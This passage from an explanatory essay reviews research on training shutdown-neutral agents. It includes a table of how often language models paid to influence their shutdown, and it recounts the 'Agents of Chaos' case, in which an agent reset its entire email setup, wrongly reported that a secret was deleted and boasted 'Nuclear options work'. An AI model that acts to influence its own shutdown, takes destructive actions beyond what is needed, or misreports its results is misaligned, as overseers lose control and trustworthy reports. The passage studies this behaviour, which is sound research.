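Thornley et al., in *Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice*, trained simple agents to collect coins on small grids, where they could choose between a shorter and a longer life. An agent plays the same grid many times, and its reward shrinks each time it repeats a length. It can't remember its earlier choices, so its best policy is to choose a length at random and collect as many coins as it can in that time.

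Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) extended the method to neural networks and language models in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*. They later found that the order of the options had partly driven their language model results, so they reran those experiments with larger models. The corrected results, from October 2026, appear in *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*.

On new grids, neural networks with ordinary rewards always chose the same length. Those with the new rewards scored about 0.75 on a scale where 0 means always choosing one length and 1 means choosing each equally often. They also scored 11% or 17% higher at collecting coins, depending on the training algorithm. But the coin score compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the time it chose. Thorstad points out that an agent can get a perfect score while missing any number of coins it could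 have collected by choosing a longer time, and calls such losses a "safety tax". Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense.

The test for language models used problems like the legal summary, which were unlike the ones in training. The table shows how often each model gave something up to influence its shutdown. It also covers a separate set of problems where doing so raised the average score only slightly.

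| Model | Ordinary training | Neutrality training | Ordinary training, small gain | Neutrality training, small gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B | 87% | 68% | 71% | 45% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 98% | 93% | 91% | 73% |
| Granite 4.2 8B | 86% | 66% | 76% | 48% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 94% | 75% | 93% | 71% |

A fully neutral agent would never have paid. The training made all four models more neutral, but each still paid at least about two thirds of the time on the main test.

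The training rewards random choice, but the evidence mostly suggests that it didn't simply make the models more erratic. Random noise would push a model's rate toward 50%, but Qwen3-14B went from 62% before training to 45% on the problems with a small gain. The models also still influenced their shutdown at least 95% of the time when doing so improved their work. They seem to have learned something about when not to give something up to influence their shutdown, but not yet enough to rely on.

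### An agent that deleted its own email

In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues describe a deployed agent that gave up an ability and got nothing for it. In February 2026, they ran several AI agents on separate virtual machines, each with its own email account and broad control over its files. One agent, Ash, was trying to delete an email that contained a secret. It had no tool for deleting a single message, so it reset its entire email setup and reported that the secret was gone.

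The reset affected only Ash's own machine, so the message was still there when the owner checked the mailbox on the email provider's website. Ash could no longer use its email, and the owner had to reinstall the system by hand. Setting it up the first time had already taken a lot of human help.

Shapira and colleagues point out that Ash had other options. The secret was a password, so Ash could have suggested changing it. That would have made the email harmless whether or not the reset worked, and Ash would have kept its account. Compared with that option, Ash's choice fails both the sure-loss test and the test of ex ante optimality. It passes the time-consistency test because Ash wasn't trying to restrict its later choices and lost its email only as a side effect. The case doesn't fit the definition of exploitation either, because nobody profited. Ash declared that "Nuclear options work"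 in a post about the incident the next day on a social network for AI agents.
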